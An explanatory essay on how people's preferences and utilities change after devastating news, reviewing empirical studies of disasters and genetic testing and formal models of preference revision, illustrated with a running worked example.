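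### Plans and crises after a result

After adjusting for demographic differences, Oster and colleagues find that people who know they carry the gene are more than twice as likely to retire as people who know they do not. Symptoms alone do not seem to explain this, because people who are unsure whether they carry the gene retire no more often than people who know they are free of it, even when their symptoms make the disease at least 90% likely. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) also compares these groups' investments in education and health.

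Early retirement makes sense even if a carrier's utilities have not changed, because she can expect about 50 years of healthy life and so has less time to enjoy a pension. Her decision resembles Mara's switch from the schooling to the year off, and suggests that she still cares how she spends the time she has left. However, this compares different people, and we do not know what each would have said about retirement before learning her status.

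Before clinics offered the test, many people worried that bad results would lead to suicides. Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts, or Psychiatric Hospitalization*, surveyed testing centres around the world. Of 4,527 people who had taken the test, 44 (0.97%) had a severe crisis afterwards. Five died by suicide, 21 attempted it and 18 entered hospital for psychiatric reasons. These figures include people who got good results, but even if only half got bad results and all 44 crises were among them, the rate in that group would be just under 2%.

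This is reassuring about the test, but it doesn't show how often people's rankings break down. A person might always have preferred death to the late stages of the disease, so a bad result would change her probabilities but not her utilities. Another might become indifferent to everything and stay quietly at home, so no testing centre would report a crisis. Some crises may also come from the disease rather than the news. *Critical Periods of Suicide Risk in Huntington's Disease* cites reports that as many as 13% of people with the disease die by suicide, seven to twelve times the rate in the general population.

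The small minority who take the test may be those who expect to cope with the result. If so, people who refused the test would be more likely to have a crisis if they were forced to learn their result.

### What a change in risk tolerance means

Most research on disasters measures smaller changes in preference, such as changes in people's willingness to take risks. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) uses nationally representative surveys of the same people before and after the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011. Men who experienced stronger shaking became more tolerant of risk and gambled more. The effect was almost as large five years later, but there was no such pattern among women.

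For their measure, Hanaoka and colleagues used people's answers about whether, at various prices, they would buy a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning ¥100,000. Suppose a man would pay at most ¥20,000 before the earthquake. For him, a gain of ¥80,000 just balances an equally likely loss of ¥20,000. If he would pay up to ¥30,000 after the earthquake, a gain of ¥70,000 now balances a loss of ¥30,000. The gaps between his utilities may have changed, but he still prefers more money to less, so his ranking of these outcomes is the same.

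If his utilities really have changed in this way, the fixed-utility assumption doesn't hold for him, because it requires the gaps between his utilities to stay the same as well as their order. But his ranking is far from destroyed. Economists can describe him with one ordinary utility function for money before the earthquake and another after it, and he can go on making plans with the second.

The lottery question would also be a poor way to detect a real breakdown. Someone who had become indifferent to money could give any answer at any price. If he wanted above all to be rid of his money, he would buy the ticket however much it cost, and researchers would classify him as unusually risk-seeking.

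### Changed beliefs and lost money

A person can also become more or less cautious without any change in his utility function. For *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, Cameron and Shah (2015) had randomly chosen people in rural Indonesia play games for real money. People who had recently suffered a flood or earthquake took fewer risks than people in otherwise similar villages. They also thought another disaster was more likely.

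Suppose a farmer's utility is the logarithm of his wealth. He has 100 and can play a game in which he is equally likely to win 30 or lose 20. He should accept a 50-50 gamble if the product of the two amounts of wealth he could end up with is greater than the square of his current wealth. Here 130 × 80 is 10,400 and 100² is 10,000, so he should play.

If a flood then takes 70 of his 100, the same game would leave him with 60 or 10. Since 60 × 10 = 600 is less than 30² = 900, he should now refuse. His utility function has not changed, but he is poorer and cannot afford to lose 20.

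The farmer may refuse without having lost anything. Suppose a flood after the game would take 70 from him. He should still play if he thinks the chance of a flood is 5%, but refuse if he thinks it is 20%, because he might lose 20 in the game and then another 70 in the flood. The threshold is about 9%. So an economist who sees him turn down a game he would once have accepted cannot tell from that alone whether his utilities, his wealth or his beliefs have changed.

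Cameron and Shah therefore looked beyond the results of the games and found that lost income explained some, but not all, of the extra caution. They attributed the change mainly to people's beliefs about future disasters, but could not rule out that some people's underlying attitude to risk had changed too. They also didn't have the same players' choices from before the disasters, so they had to assume that the victims would otherwise have been like people in the other villages.

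Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak (2025), in *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences*, used rainfall records and repeated surveys to compare the same Indonesians at different times. They found that each additional year of low rainfall made people more likely to be risk averse and impatient, while improving conditions were associated with the opposite change. This looks more like a response to circumstances than a lasting change in what people want, although someone's utilities could also change and then change back.

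### Results that point in different directions

Voors, Nillesen and colleagues (2012), in *Violent Conflict and Behavior*, used field experiments to study the effects of Burundi's civil war, which lasted from 1993 to 2005. Their data came from 35 randomly selected communities, and they compared people who had been exposed to different amounts of violence. Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences*, used survey measures from 64 countries. Kibris and Uler studied men who had served in the Turkish army as conscripts, some of them in areas of armed conflict. The results do not form a consistent pattern:

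| Study | Willingness to take risks | Patience | Generosity to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanaoka and colleagues, Japanese earthquake | Higher among men | – | – |
| Cameron and Shah, Indonesian disasters | Lower | – | – |
| Jaramillo and colleagues, Indonesian low rainfall | Lower | Lower | – |
| Voors and colleagues, war in Burundi | Higher | Lower | Higher, towards neighbours |
| Constantino and colleagues, disasters in 64 countries | Lower | Lower | Lower |
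| Kibris and Uler, Turkish conscripts | Higher with exposure, but extremely low after direct trauma | – | – |

In a 2015 review of research on the stability of preferences, Chuang and Schechter found "amazingly divergent results" for disasters and civil wars. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the events. The Turkish results suggest that it matters whether someone was near the fighting or personally had a traumatic experience of it. Age may matter too. In *Scarred by Nature*, Gavresi and Sintos (2025) found that people who had been through a natural disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 were more risk averse later in life.

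Differences in method may also be responsible. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that researchers who question people only after a disaster may mistake earlier differences between them for its effects. For example, bolder people may have been more likely to stay in a dangerous place. Questioning the same people before and after solves this problem, but it does not separate utilities from beliefs or wealth, since all of these can change between the two surveys.

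The findings on generosity are closer to Mara's case than those on risk. If two outcomes differ only in how much money a person gets, a change in her attitude to risk will not change which one she prefers. But if she becomes more generous, she may switch from preferring to keep 10 for herself to preferring to keep 6 while her neighbour gets 4, although neither option involves any risk. The people in Burundi who had seen more violence may have changed in this way, but wanting to give a neighbour more is a much smaller change than wanting to give everything away.

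### Shaken but unharmed in Italy

The most careful attempt to separate changed preferences from changed circumstances is *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026), which examines the earthquake that struck the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people. The paper studies people who felt the shaking but lived where it did little or no damage. These households got none of the reconstruction money. In two survey waves before the earthquake and two after it, the Bank of Italy asked people how they would choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later.

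Molnar and colleagues used the answers to calculate each household's *discount factor*, the value today of one euro received in a year. The average before the earthquake was about 0.92. The discount factor of shaken households fell by about 0.055 relative to unshaken households in the rest of Italy, and by about 0.06 relative to unshaken households within 125 km of the epicentre. This is roughly the difference between the median Italian household and one at the 25th percentile of patience.

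People may also say that they want money sooner because they have become poorer, not more impatient. Molnar and colleagues therefore looked at household spending, which rises when people become more impatient but not when they become poorer. In the simplest case they consider, a household with lifetime income Y spends Y/(1 + β) now, where β is its discount factor. If Y is 200 and the household becomes more impatient, so that β falls from 0.92 to 0.87, spending rises from 104 to 107. If Y instead falls to 190 and β stays at 0.92, spending falls to 99.

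Among households with enough savings to choose freely, nondurable spending rose by about €2,100 a year, or 11%, relative to the rest of Italy. These households also saved less for seven years. But the evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on stated patience. When Molnar and colleagues reassigned the shaking at random among municipalities, they got an effect as large 1% of the time for stated patience, but 41% of the time for spending in the comparison with nearby households.

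Molnar and colleagues also considered whether changed beliefs could explain the results. Greater uncertainty about the future should make people save more, but the earthquake-affected households saved less. People who expected to die sooner would have a reason to spend more now, but this would explain the whole effect only if a 40-year-old expected to live 21 more years instead of 42. The affected households did not buy more disaster insurance, though this is weak evidence about their beliefs, because the Italian state often rebuilds private homes. Molnar and colleagues think stress is the most likely cause. Patience fell most among people over 70 and those already in poor health, but the survey did not measure stress directly, and they acknowledge that beliefs and preferences remain hard to separate.

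If they are right, the earthquake changed people's utilities and reversed the order of some sure outcomes. At a discount factor of 0.92, €110 in a year is worth about €101 today, so a person would rather wait for it than take €100 now. At 0.87, it is worth about €96, so she would take the €100. She would still prefer €110 to €100 if both were available today. This is good evidence that the fixed-utility assumption is not always true of people, but it is not evidence of a breakdown.

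It also doesn't isolate the effect of news, because people all over Italy heard about the earthquake, including those in the comparison groups. Any effect the news had on everyone would cancel out when Molnar and colleagues compared shaken households with unshaken ones. The same applies to the comparison between stronger and weaker shaking in Japan.

### The people who are missing from the surveys

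The people most likely to have lost their preference rankings are also the hardest to study. Molnar and colleagues left out households in damaged areas because their answers about money might reflect the cost of rebuilding. This was sensible, since they wanted to isolate changes in patience, and stated patience had fallen more than twice as much in those areas as elsewhere. But it removed most of the people who had lost homes or relatives.

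Others may stop taking part, since someone who no longer cares about anything has little reason to spend an hour discussing her savings with an interviewer. Molnar and colleagues checked for this and found that the households that dropped out had been about as patient beforehand as those that stayed, with average discount factors of 0.910 and 0.917. Shaking did not predict whether people moved away or died, but in the full sample it slightly predicted whether they refused another interview. People refuse for many ordinary reasons, but we would also expect this result if a few people had broken down.

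A few such people would be almost impossible to detect in this way. The sample before the earthquake included 511 households that were later shaken by it. If 2% of them had lost all interest in money and refused to answer, that would be about ten households, too few to stand out among the others that drop out of a long survey. Their earlier answers might also have been normal, in which case comparing the past patience of those who left and those who stayed would not reveal them either.

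Researchers could look for breakdowns more directly by asking people, before and after a disaster, whether they would rather have €100 or €200 today. The answer does not depend on patience, attitude to risk or beliefs about the future. Someone who afterwards chose the €100, or truly did not care which she got, would have changed in a way that the usual questions about lotteries and delayed payments cannot identify. Interviewers would still need to ask her why, since she might have misunderstood or suspected a trick. They would also have to seek out the people who had stopped answering.

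## Re-calibrating the value function after the news

Mara has read that the ship is lost, and she still has to decide what to do with her savings. If her old utility function no longer describes what she wants, we can replace it with a new one and still treat her as maximising expected utility. *Re-calibration* means replacing the function under a stated rule that links the new one to the old. Without such a rule, any new function would be acceptable, and we could not use expected-utility theory to predict or criticise what she did next.

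Philosophers, economists and a researcher on artificial agents have proposed such rules, mostly for milder changes than hers. Some of the rules allow very little change, while others allow so much that it is hard to see what they rule out.

### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Richard Bradley compares three rules by what they hold fixed.

| Rule | What may change | What stays fixed |
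|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Only how the agent compares things within each cell of some partition |

Under classical conditioning, Mara learns C for certain and adopts the preferences she already had on the supposition of C.

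Jeffrey conditioning also covers news that leaves her uncertain. Suppose a sailor she only half trusts tells her, before the letter comes, that he saw wreckage, and her confidence that the ship is safe falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Her new probability for any other proposition B is the average of her old probabilities for B given S and given C, weighted by 0.3 and 0.7. The schooling now has an expected utility of 3 and the year off 3.3, so she changes her plan while still unsure whether the ship is safe.

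The same rule covers the earlier suggestion that Mara might come to expect peace from giving her money away. Suppose that, given C, giving everything away would be worth 20 to her if it brought her peace and −30 if it did not. She puts the chance of peace at 0.2, so the average is −20, as in her table. If reading the letter raises her estimate to 0.8, the average becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−30) = 10. Giving everything away moves from last place to first, although she wants peace as much as before.

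If she expects no peace and wants to be rid of the money anyway, we need generalised conditioning. Bradley gives the formula

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ | X),

where v is the agent's old desirability function, w is her new one, q gives her new probabilities, and the Aᵢ are the cells of a partition. To find the new desirability of X, we take each way in which X could be true, start from its old desirability, and add whatever the change has added to the cell it belongs to. Then we average the results. Everything within a cell moves up or down together.

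Suppose Mara could give her savings to a hospital or to a church. Before the letter, these were worth −15 and −25 to her given C, and she thought them equally likely if she gave everything away, which is why that act was worth −20. The letter then raises the act as a whole to 10, an increase of 30. By the formula, the hospital is now worth 15 and the church 5. Mara has kept her old opinion that the hospital is better by 10, and can use it to decide where the money goes. (Subtracting v from w assumes that we can put her old and new desirabilities on one scale.)

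After a reversal, the rule gives her guidance about options that the letter did not affect directly. But the 10 is an input that the formula does not explain. The guidance also depends on the partition. If we put gifts to the hospital and gifts to the church in separate cells, we need a new desirability for each, and nothing carries over. If we use only the cells S and C, all her preferences given C stay the same, so no reversal is possible.

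Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, cites Bradley's result that, for any two pairs of probability and desirability functions, generalised conditioning on some partition will turn one pair into the other. Calling a change generalised conditioning therefore rules out nothing until one specifies the partition. Bradley expects preferences within the partition's cells to change when the way someone learns a fact has a non-rational effect on her, as when she discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Reading about a daughter's death could easily have such an effect.

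Flattening is harder to describe with the rule. If the letter makes all three of Mara's acts worth 0, the formula with the first partition gives 5 for the hospital and −5 for the church, so she still prefers the hospital. To make her indifferent to everything, we would also have to remove the preferences within every cell, however finely we divided the possibilities, and then there would be no preferences left to carry over. Bradley's theorem about the rule excludes such an agent anyway, because it assumes that her preferences are unbounded before and after the change, and a constant desirability function is bounded.

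### When new outcomes come into view

Bradley's formula requires the agent to have already assigned a desirability to everything they might now choose. The Crow warrior on the reservation had never assigned one to ploughing. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theory to agents whose lists of states and outcomes change. In one of its examples, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant has never thought of a tsunami, or has thought of one but not of the direction it might come from.

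Dietrich treats each outcome that an agent has in mind as a set of more detailed "objective" outcomes. An outcome is *preserved* if she has exactly the same set in mind before and after her awareness changes. He derives from six axioms that the agent maximises expected utility at every stage and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules. The utilities of preserved outcomes may change only from u to a·u + b, where a is positive. The probabilities of preserved events may change only in proportion to one another, and enough probabilities never change. If her awareness stays the same, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

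Suppose that after the letter Mara thinks for the first time of endowing a lifeboat. Her three old outcomes had utilities of 0, 3 and −20. They might now have utilities of 1, 7 and −39, but this changes only the zero and unit of the scale. The rule keeps the new idea from changing her old ranking, but it allows the lifeboat any utility, so it doesn't help her decide how much to value it.

Since a must be positive, Dietrich's agent can neither reverse her ranking of preserved outcomes nor become indifferent between them. We could still fit Mara's reversal into the theory if giving everything away was not preserved. Perhaps she used to think of it as a single outcome and now distinguishes giving to the families of the drowned sailors from giving to anyone else. The old outcome is then no longer among those she considers, and none of the three rules relates the utilities of the two new ones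 to the old −20. This resembles the redescription that can reconcile any pair of choices, except that Mara must really have begun to draw the distinction.

The theory permits too much in the warrior's case, because none of his old outcomes is on his new list and so anything he now wants satisfies the rule about utilities. Continuing to use the word "honour" would not help. If the word used to cover deeds in battle and now covers good harvests, it refers to a different set of objective outcomes, and Dietrich would not count it as preserved.

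In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe a similar proposal from Bradley's later work. When a person becomes aware of new alternatives, she should keep her old attitudes, conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. When alternatives drop out, she should adopt the attitudes she already had conditional on those that remain. This works for Mara, who had views about what to do if the ship was lost, but it doesn't help someone whose remaining alternatives are all new to him.

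### Translating utilities into a new picture of the world

An agent may still be able to value new outcomes by their resemblance to old ones. De Blanc (2011) proposes a method for this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of what the world contains.

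His solution is to map each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to. Suppose the warrior's old model had two outcomes, being honoured (worth 10) and being disgraced (worth 0), and his new model also has two:

| New outcome | Counts as being honoured | Counts as being disgraced | Translated utility |
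|---|---|---|---|
| Farming well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Farming badly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

He should therefore prefer to farm well. If the probabilities in the two rows were swapped, he should prefer to farm badly, so what he should prefer depends on where the map comes from.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models: how their states respond to the agent's actions and what the agent observes in each state. With a good map, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and matching states should look alike to the agent. De Blanc's program searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that minimizes the total error.

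De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. Standing at the right-hand end kept its utility of 1, and every other position had 0. This seems right, although de Blanc allows that one might conceivably want the agent to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

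The warrior's two models might match just as well. Suppose effort used to bring him honour and praise, and idleness disgrace and scorn. On the reservation, effort brings good crops and praise, and idleness poor crops and scorn. The structures are then identical, so farming well is worth 10 and farming badly 0. But suppose government officials also praise young men who give up Crow customs and scorn those who keep them. Giving up the customs would then have the same place in the structure as honour once did, so it would also be worth 10. The warrior would probably object that he never wanted praise from these people. We could specify in the model who gives the praise, but the more such details we add, the less the two worlds resemble each other and the less definite the map becomes.

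De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it requires too much computation when there are many. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, which would be more useful for the warrior's case.

Translated utilities are averages of old ones, so no life on the reservation could be worth more to the warrior than the best outcome of his old life. For the same reason, translation cannot undo flattening. If being honoured and being disgraced are both worth c to him, then farming well is worth 0.8c + 0.2c = c, and so is farming badly. Translation does not describe a reversal either. Mara's model of the world may have changed only in her certainty about the ship, in which case each outcome maps to itself and translation returns her old ranking.

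### Looking more closely at the options

An agent can also revise her values by describing her options in finer detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and expect to have to split it or fight over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so both can have what they want.

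In their model, the agent takes an act A and distinguishes two ways of doing it, with utilities u₁ and u₂. Beforehand she doesn't know what these will turn out to be. London and Mohseni require her present valuation to equal the valuation she expects to have afterwards:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where q is the probability, once she has drawn the distinction, that she would do A in the first way. She may expect to learn something, but she may not expect A to turn out better or worse on average than she now thinks.

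Suppose that after the letter Mara still values a year off at 3. She could spend it with her sister or alone. She thinks that, after reflection, one of these will be worth 7 to her and the other −1, but she doesn't know which. If each is equally likely to be the better one, each has an expected value of 3, as the principle requires. But if she reflects before choosing, she can pick the better one and get 7, so reflection is worth 4 to her.

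The general proof uses the fact that the larger of u₁ and u₂ is never less than an average of the two, and is greater whenever they differ. If A is the act she now thinks best and there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, her expected utility after reflection therefore exceeds U₀(A). Good's theorem also compares a maximum with an average, but it concerns facts about the world rather than what the agent's own options are worth to her.

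Reflection also takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each further distinction brings a smaller expected gain and all take the same time and effort, the agent should continue as long as the gain at least offsets them. If Mara's expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the time and effort for each distinction lower her utility by 1, she should draw three distinctions and stop, with a net expected gain of 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

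The theorem does not apply if Mara foresees a reversal. She values giving everything away at −20 now but expects to value it at 10 later, which the principle forbids. London and Mohseni say that they are modelling a clearer understanding of commitments the agent already has, and that preference transformation is a different problem.

Their approach is more useful for gaps. Mara's two utility functions disagreed about giving everything away, which was worth −20 by one and 10 by the other. In Bradley's version of this idea, an undecided person is like a group of "avatars" who disagree, and she makes up her mind by losing some of them. Nothing in the model determines which ones she should lose. London and Mohseni describe a way out in which she need not lose any. Suppose Mara realises that she could give everything to the sailors' families and live with one of them, or give it to strangers and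 live alone:

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Year off | 3 | 3 |
| Give to the families and live with them | 5 | 12 |
| Give to strangers and live alone | −45 | 8 |

If she thought the two ways of giving were equally likely, their averages are still −20 and 10. But living with the families is now the best option under both functions, so she can choose it without deciding between them. Reflection will not always lead to such an option. London and Mohseni prove only that there is some chance of it unless the agent has already ruled it out.

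The model can also represent options that nobody has yet thought of by including a catch-all act, "something else", and treating new options as ways of doing it. This would suit Plenty Coups, who hoped for some unknown good after the buffalo. We could describe his hope as a utility of, say, 2 for the catch-all. If the catch-all later divides into farming, worth 6, and boarding school, worth −2, and he had thought them equally likely, their average is 2, so his hope was reasonable, and he can now choose farming. Someone who had never considered life after the buffalo would have no starting value for the catch-all.

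How much reflection can help after flattening depends on how far the indifference extends. A bereaved person may say that she doesn't care what happens to her savings because she is thinking of her options only in general terms. If Mara values the year off at 0 but suspects that a year with her sister would be worth 4 and a year alone −4, or the reverse, reflection is worth 4 to her and could give her a reason to act. If she is sure that more detailed descriptions would also leave her indifferent, u₁ always equals u₂, and she gains nothing from reflection.

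### Commitment and the intensity of an experience

These rules describe how a ranking changes, or should change, but they don't explain why the same letter might overturn one person's ranking and leave another's intact. Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model to explain this difference. In their example, Doyle and Paris prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, and both enrol to study medicine. They then witness the tragic death of a patient, which teaches them nothing new about medicine. Doyle switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

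Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by *commitment*, which is how hard a preference is to dislodge. An experience can prompt new preferences, and it does so with a certain intensity. If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, it overturns Doyle's preference, which has a commitment of 6, but not Paris's, which has a commitment of 8. A preference can be weak and still be hard to dislodge. Most people would not do much to have $1,010 in the bank rather than $1,000, but it might take conversion to a religion of poverty to make them prefer the smaller sum. So the gap of 23 between Mara's utilities for the year off and for giving everything away would not show how easily grief could reverse her preference.

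In the model, if the agent's ranking changes, her new ranking is the one that fits the experience while giving up the least total commitment. Her ranking changes only if the intensity of the experience is at least as great as that total.

Suppose that, given C, Mara's commitment is 4 to preferring the year off to the schooling, 3 to preferring the year off to giving everything away, and 2 to preferring the schooling to giving everything away. The letter suggests that giving everything away is better than the year off. Three strict rankings fit this:

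| New ranking, best first | Commitment she gives up |
|---|---|
| Give everything away, year off, schooling | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Schooling, give everything away, year off | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Give everything away, schooling, year off | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |

If the letter has an intensity of 5 or more, she adopts the first ranking, which is the partial reversal discussed above. If its intensity is only 4, she keeps her old ranking. The model can also describe flattening, as the result of an experience that suggests indifference between all three acts. She would have to give up all three preferences, so the experience would need an intensity of at least 9.

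Strohmaier and Messerli set aside cases where someone loses a preference without replacing it, or where options appear or disappear, so their model does not yet cover gaps or the situation of the Crow. They also admit that intensity would be difficult to measure separately from its effects, and suggest starting with how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The model needs such a measure because, if our only evidence for Paris's commitment of 8 is that she stayed in medicine, calling it an 8 only redescribes what she did.

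### Recovering from indifference

None of the rules discussed so far can get a ranking out of completely flat utilities. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's reason-based decision theory, which Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, does better because it stores part of the agent's values outside the utilities. As in the model of non-informational preference change described earlier, preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the agent at the time. But a *weighing relation*, which ranks sets of properties, stays the same.

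Suppose the year off would give Mara rest and leave her enough for food, the schooling would only leave her enough for food, and giving everything away would do neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both rest and food first, then food alone, then rest alone, then neither.

| What motivates her | Her ranking of the three acts |
|---|---|
| Rest and food | Year off, then schooling, then giving everything away |
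| Food only | Year off and schooling equal, then giving everything away |
| Nothing | Indifferent between all three |

If the letter stops both properties from motivating her, she becomes indifferent between all three acts. When hunger matters to her again, she will again want to keep some money, and when she wants rest again, her whole earlier ranking will return. This recovery depends entirely on her weighing relation, which persisted while her utilities were flat. Many people regain their old interests after grieving, so the description seems to fit some of them, but it does not predict when the properties will begin to matter again.

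Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that the weighing relation is always stable. They see no principle of rationality that would force people to always weigh the same reasons in the same way, and a psychological law to that effect would be a bold claim. They also regard the weighing relation as a kind of preference. If they are right, the theory still makes something very like the fixed-utility assumption, but about reasons instead of outcomes. It has no rule for a person who weighs reasons differently because of the news.

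### Is one new ranking more reasonable than another?

Mara used to rank the schooling between taking the year off and giving everything away. Now that she would rather give everything away than take the year off, consistency requires her to change at least one other preference, but it does not determine which.

Grüne-Yanoff discusses a case with the same structure. Someone prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. After sampling both menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan. Her new ranking, from best to worst, could be Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; or Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Generalised conditioning does not determine which, because it needs the new desirabilities of all three restaurants as inputs.

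Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's model lacks a principle of *conservatism*: a person is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with her others until she has reasons against it at least as good as her reasons for it. She should therefore change no more than she has to. He gives three justifications for this. Revising preferences takes effort, and giving some of them up can be very hard. Preferences also store the results of earlier reasoning, which she may have forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to carry out long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves.

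These reasons have some force for Mara. She formed her view of the year off when she could think about the loss calmly, and it may be wiser than any she forms in the first week of grief. But conservatism doesn't single out one new ranking. Each of the first two restaurant rankings reverses two of the three original comparisons, while the third reverses all of them, so counting changes rules out only the third. The same is true of the three rankings in Mara's commitment table.

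Grüne-Yanoff also considers counting the changes in desirability, but this does not break Mara's tie either, because each ranking can be produced by changing one number. Raising the desirability of giving everything away from −20 to 10 produces the first ranking in that table, and lowering the desirability of the year off from 3 to −25 produces the second.

We need to know more about Mara to break the tie. In Strohmaier and Messerli's model, her commitments break it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference revision, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with Bradley's, lets some preferences change before others. If the letter has unsettled only Mara's attitude to giving everything away, the comparisons involving that act should change first, and she should adopt the first ranking. In both models, however, the extra information is about Mara's psychology, which determines which change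 counts as the smallest and therefore the one she is rationally advised to make.

Conservatism also implies that if the letter caused Mara to want to give everything away without giving her any reason to, she is still justified in preferring the year off, because nothing has defeated that preference. The models of revision do not address this, because they take the new preference as given and cover only what else should change to accommodate it. They apply to a person who cannot help wanting something new, but they do not show that she ought to want it.

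Conservatism also stops favouring her old ranking once she has lost it. Suppose that a month later she still wants to give everything away, and a friend urges her to go back to her earlier view. Her reversed ranking is consistent, she now plans by it, and returning to the old one would be another disruptive change. A principle that favours keeping whatever preferences a person has will favour keeping these too. To argue that she should go back, her friend would need a reason to prefer the year off other than that she used to prefer it, such as that she will need food in winter.

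## Choosing before the news when one's utilities may change

The rules for forming new utilities apply once Mara has read the letter. But if she foresees that she may then want to give everything away, she can act today by leaving the letter unopened or by putting her savings in a trust that can pay for the schooling or the year off but can never make a gift. If the ship is safe, the trust makes no difference, because she would pay the school anyway. If the ship is lost and her ranking reverses, the trust leaves her with the year off.

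The trust raises the value of reading the letter from 7.0 to 9.3 by Mara's present utilities, so by those utilities she should set it up. But after reading the letter she would think the trust a mistake, and she would have to live with it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which of a person's utilities should count in such a choice. He rejects three existing answers and defends a fourth, which is to combine the utilities. But first, why shouldn't Mara simply use the utilities she has now?

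### Using present utilities alone

Sometimes present utilities seem to be the right ones to use. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, an earlier blog post by the same author, describes a case in which you expect your political views to drift from liberal to illiberal over the next 20 years. You can choose now which immigration policy your country will have then. You should choose the liberal one, because you think your later views will be wrong.

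In another of the post's examples, you love Disney water parks and can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but you know you will no longer enjoy them by then. Joining the list would be silly, even if you would very much like to go today.

The post explains the difference by dividing utility into three parts. The first covers what is objectively valuable, such as a just immigration policy, and only your present view of it counts. The second covers passing experiences, such as a day at a water park, and only the view of the self who has them counts. The third covers things like friendships and careers, which matter to you even when they are not going on. The views of your present and future selves all count here, and a view counts for more the longer you will hold it.

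This would make Mara's choice depend on why she ranks giving everything away last. If she thinks it is wrong to make herself a burden on others, her present view decides the choice. But if she mainly expects poverty to be miserable, her later view matters, because the later Mara would be the one living in poverty and she might not mind it.

Someone could reply that Mara's present utilities already include any concern for her later wishes. Pettigrew answers by distinguishing a person's *local* utilities, which record what she values at one time, from the utilities she should use to make a decision. The −20 is a local utility, so it doesn't settle how much weight Mara should give to a later self who disagrees with it.

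### Looking for values that do not conflict

Pettigrew first rejects the view that people's values never really change. Suppose you enjoy lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend asks which to bring you on Friday. You should ask for chocolate. You value the pleasure of eating all week, and only its source changes. To apply this to careers or bereavement, we could say that a person always values getting what she endorses at the time. We would then value a life by adding up how far she gets what she endorses at each moment.

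This is close to Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are fixed, but it gives too little weight to present preferences. It implies that Mara should leave her money available to give away if her later self would even slightly prefer that, however much she dreads it now. It can also make a reasonable project look pointless. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Chinara badly wants to have written a novel but knows she will stop caring once she finishes it. She does not have what she wants while she is writing, and she no longer wants it afterwards, yet writing the book would surely not be irrational.

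The second answer is to consult the person's preferences about her own preferences. Giang values seriousness and dislikes frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He can act on that wish by spending time with a friend who has the balance he admires. Similarly, if Mara would hate to become someone who wastes her savings, she has a reason to set up the trust.

But such second-order preferences can change along with the first-order ones. After the letter, Mara might be glad to have become someone who doesn't care about money. We would then have to ask which second-order preferences should count, and appealing to third-order ones could start a regress. Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should take priority. If Giang's first-order and second-order preferences conflict, he could remove the conflict by giving up his wish to be more frivolous.

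The third answer is that there is one true utility function, and a change in someone's values is a change in their opinion about it. Earlier, Mara's utility for giving everything away rose from −20 to 10 when she came to expect peace from it. On this view, every change in her values likewise comes from a new belief, but the belief is about what is valuable.

Her problem would then be about evidence. If she thinks grief would show her the truth about money, she should take that into account now. If she thinks it would only cloud her judgment, she should keep her present opinion. Similarly, someone who has just taken magic mushrooms should not believe that he will soon be floating in outer space.

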